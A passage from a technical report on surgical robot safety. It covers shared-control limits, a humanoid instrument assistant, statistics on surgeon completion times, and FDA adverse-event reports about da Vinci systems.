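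The experiment measured time, needle angle, recognition accuracy and workload, but not whether a misreading ever caused a pull on the silicone hard enough to tear tissue. It also included only 36 assisted stitches, too few to expect one injury if the rate were 1 in 100 stitches.

### Limits that hold whatever the surgeon intends

A *virtual fixture* is a software constraint that acts on the instrument like a ruler or a wall. A guiding fixture keeps the instrument on a path, so the robot has to know which path the surgeon wants. A forbidden region keeps the instrument away from something delicate, such as a nerve, whatever the surgeon is trying to do. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) cites two shared-control systems for cutting bone that improved accuracy and reduced the surgeon's workload.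 Bone is an easier case because it keeps its shape. Soft tissue moves as the patient breathes and as instruments press on it, so the robot has to keep updating the boundary.

Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, present a controller that changes the user's command only when necessary. If the user asks for action $u_{\text{user}}$, the controller solves

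$$\min_u\ (u-u_{\text{user}})^\top Q\,(u-u_{\text{user}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{\text{next}}\in S$$

for every disturbance within fixed bounds. The matrix $Q$ determines how much a change in each direction counts. The set $S$ is a safe set like the one in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but here the adversary controls measurement noise and delay instead of a person's movements. The user can push the joystick in any direction without breaking the guarantee.

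In a simulated maze, 66 people steered a robot with and without this controller. With the controller, they had no collisions, finished faster and reported a lower workload. The comparison of times left out collisions and the delays they caused, so people weren't faster simply because they avoided crashes.

However, people who had used the controller first were slower when they later worked without it, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of reliance. One participant said they chose shorter, more aggressive routes because of the assistance. Such routes are harmless if the controller's limits are right, but a surgeon who trusts a misplaced boundary may approach a nerve faster than they would alone.

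Chaubey and colleagues also ran five trials with a physical arm. A user guided a peg 19 mm wide through passages 32 mm wide between rigid blocks, and the controller allowed for position errors of up to 3 mm. The peg never hit a block. The guarantee depends mainly on the mathematics, which assumes that the arm's movements follow a known linear model and that the errors stay within their bounds. Tissue that stretches and shifts would make both assumptions harder to satisfy.

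The controllers in Zhang and colleagues' study have no such guarantee. The operator and the robot both apply force to the same simulated instrument, and the robot learns to steer it around an obstacle. Two of the training methods subtract points for getting too close to the obstacle, so good progress can make up for a brief collision. The other method, *epigraph* training, treats safety as a separate constraint based on the worst moment still to come.

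Two people then tested six trained controllers in ten runs each. Two controllers trained with penalties reached the goal every time, but the instrument overlapped the obstacle about 2 percent of the time on average. Both epigraph controllers also reached the goal every time and never touched the obstacle. The success rate alone would not have distinguished these four controllers.

The researchers also varied the simulated partner that the robot trained with. When that partner learned alongside the robot, the controllers later pushed against the real operators at least 90 percent of the time that both were applying force. The robot had learned to cooperate with a partner that behaved unlike a person. The study used only two operators and rigid obstacles, so it can't establish how safe any of these methods would be in surgery.

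A limit that ignores intent also applies when the surgeon has a good reason to cross it. If a vessel inside a forbidden region starts to bleed, the surgeon has to reach it with a clamp, so someone must be able to switch the limit off quickly. If the robot decides when to do so, its safety again depends on inferring what the surgeon wants.

### A humanoid that brings instruments

In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid assistant in a mock operating room. The robot, a Unitree G1, fetched items such as syringes, gauze and instruments and handed them to a surgeon. Large AI models interpreted speech and camera images and planned the tasks.

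The robot keeps its estimate of the surgeon's progress separate from its own list of tasks. If it predicts that the surgeon will soon finish disinfecting the skin, it may start preparing the next instrument. But it can't carry out a task that depends on disinfection until it has seen or heard evidence that the surgeon has finished. A wrong prediction can therefore send the robot to the supply table unnecessarily, but it can't by itself make the robot hand over an instrument at the wrong moment.

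Three layers protect the surgeon:

- While walking, the robot slows as it approaches a protected area around the surgeon, and stops at the boundary.
- During a handover, an AI model watches the camera images and makes the robot move away if the surgeon comes unexpectedly close.
- A separate monitor stops the robot if it detects abnormal force, excessive joint speed or persistent shaking. The robot then stays still until someone resets it.

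In tests by Jia and colleagues, the robot delivered the right object in 14 of 15 single-object trials and completed six of seven longer tasks. When the surgeon changed the order of a request partway through, it succeeded in 13 of 16 trials and took 1.2 seconds to update its plan. A version that replanned all unfinished tasks succeeded in 11 and took 3.6 seconds. The paper gives completion times only for successful runs, which leaves out the cases where a surgeon might have waited longest.

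The safety tests were very small. When the hazard was not visible to the cameras, the robot responded properly in two of five trials without the separate monitor and in all five with it. Five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate of 45 percent.

The monitor reacted to abnormal force in about 0.02 seconds, while the camera-based layer took 4.8 seconds. A person walking at the 1.6 metres per second that factory standards assume would cover almost 8 metres in those 4.8 seconds. The camera layer therefore can't protect someone who moves suddenly, and the force monitor usually can't detect anything until contact has begun.

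None of these layers directly protects the patient, whose main risk from such an assistant may be a late or missing instrument. Stopping until someone resets the robot is reasonable when it is carrying gauze across the room, but stopping would be riskier if it were holding tissue away from a surgeon's blade.

### Mean times and the slowest surgeon

Another study, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, July 2026), used the same type of humanoid to perform surgery. The robot held ordinary keyhole instruments while a surgeon teleoperated it from a console, so it did not infer the surgeon's goals. The study is useful here because it reports standard deviations as well as means, and some of the standard deviations are larger than the means.

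Thirteen surgeons did a standard training exercise, moving six small objects across a pegboard and back. They did it by hand, with the humanoid, and with a da Vinci Xi. The table gives the mean time and standard deviation in seconds.

| Method | All surgeons | Junior surgeons | Senior surgeons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 877.8 ± 774.3 | 1,234.2 ± 881.4 | 450.2 ± 329.5 |
| Humanoid | 560.1 ± 595.5 | 765.1 ± 726.3 | 273.0 ± 86.6 |
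| da Vinci Xi | 118.2 ± 56.7 | 146.7 ± 58.1 | 78.4 ± 19.6 |

A standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their mean. It doesn't give the worst result. The humanoid's mean time minus one standard deviation is negative, which is impossible, so the times can't follow a bell curve. A few very slow runs must have raised both the mean and the standard deviation.

Because no time can be negative, the published figures do limit how slow the slowest surgeon was. For $n$ times with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$,

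$$m+\frac{(n-1)s^2}{n\,m}\ \le\ \text{slowest time}\ \le\ m+\frac{(n-1)s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The slowest time was therefore between about 1,500 and 3,210 seconds by hand, between about 1,140 and 2,450 seconds with the humanoid, and between 143 and 298 seconds with the da Vinci. So even the slowest surgeon on the da Vinci was faster than the average on the humanoid, and finished within the exercise's usual limit of 300 seconds.

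Thirteen surgeons took part, but these calculations use 11 completion times by hand and 12 for each robot, because only those numbers make the averages for junior and senior surgeons match the overall averages. If the missing times are from runs that surgeons could not finish, the true spread is wider than the table shows.

The limits apply only to the surgeons in the study. A standard deviation gives a much weaker guarantee about future runs. If results follow a bell curve, the probability of a result more than three standard deviations above the mean is about 0.1 percent. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the probability could be as high as 10 percent, even when the mean and standard deviation are known exactly.

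The fast plan at the bench has a mean cost of 14.5, a standard deviation of 19.6 and a worst case of 100. A plan with a cost of 41 in 35 percent of cycles and zero in the rest would have almost the same mean and standard deviation, but its worst case would be 41.

The overall standard deviation also combines variation between surgeons with variation between each surgeon's attempts. For the humanoid, it falls from 595.5 seconds among all surgeons to 86.6 seconds among the senior ones. A patient with an experienced surgeon would want to know how much that surgeon's results vary between operations, and measuring this requires repeated attempts by the same surgeon.

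Liang and colleagues then used the humanoid to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. The surgeon spent 56 minutes actively controlling the robot in the first operation and 32 in the second. The faster operation was the one with a minor bile leak and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled.

The active times exclude pauses. The first operation had two pauses of more than three minutes and the second had three, mostly to recalibrate or reposition the robot or to change instruments. The instruments stayed still during recalibration, and the pauses caused no reported harm. But anyone estimating the risk of an interruption would need to know how long the longest pause lasted and what the surgeon was doing when it began.

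### What accident reports can and can't show

Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received from 2000 to 2013, a period with about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. From 2007, the combined rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed near 83 per 100,000 operations.

One category, with 1,078 reports, included instruments that moved without a command from the surgeon and instruments that failed to work. These reports involved 52 injuries and two deaths. In 1,104 cases, a technical problem interrupted the operation, and the team had to restart the robot, switch to another technique or reschedule. Many of the interruptions began when the robot's own safety system detected a fault. Stopping may well have been the right response, but it still disrupted the operation.

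The overall rate also averages over large differences between types of surgery. Heart, chest, head and neck operations had 52.2 reported deaths per 100,000, compared with 5.7 for gynaecology, urology and general surgery. The first group is often riskier with or without a robot. Half of the 86 death reports sampled listed the inherent risks of surgery as the cause, and almost a third gave no cause.

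In a newer count, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, Hsieh and Huang (2025) found 66,651 reports from an estimated 15.9 million da Vinci operations between January 2015 and June 2025. Per 100,000 operations, there were 55.2 reported injuries (roughly 8,800 in total), 3.1 reported deaths (roughly 490 in total), 21.8 switches to another technique and 2.1 abandoned operations.

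The reported injury rate for the da Vinci SP was about 30 times the rate for the X and Xi models. This difference is too large to ignore, but it doesn't show that the SP is 30 times as dangerous, because surgeons may use it for different operations, and hospitals and the manufacturer may report its problems differently. For similar reasons, the lower overall rate since 2015 doesn't prove that robotic surgery has become safer.

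The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that reports alone can't establish how often an event happens or what caused it. Many events go unreported, and the device's role in a reported event may be unverified. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. In Alemzadeh and colleagues' data, only about 2 percent of the reports were voluntary. The malfunction rate calculated from the reports was 0.46 percent of operations, compared with an average of 3 percent in studies by individual hospitals.

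Data from other countries have similar gaps. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* found 140 reports about robots for joint surgery from 2012 to 2025, and companies had submitted 137 of them. The number of operations was available for only two financial years, too few to calculate how the rate of reports per operation changed over time.

These records contain almost no evidence about how well robots infer a surgeon's goal, because the da Vinci operations they cover relied mainly on teleoperation. A report that an instrument moved without a command describes a malfunction, not an error in inferring the goal. If hospitals adopted shared control, reports would need to include the goal the robot inferred, the surgeon's actual goal and how strongly the robot was assisting at the time.

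No surgical study found for this report has measured how a robot's inference of the surgeon's objective affects the rate of rare harms. Measuring this in patients would take a very large trial, since even a reported injury rate of 55 per 100,000 operations is only about one in 1,800. Researchers could learn how severe misreadings are much sooner by deliberately giving a shared-control system the wrong gesture while someone stitches artificial tissue, and measuring the highest force on the needle before the person regains control.
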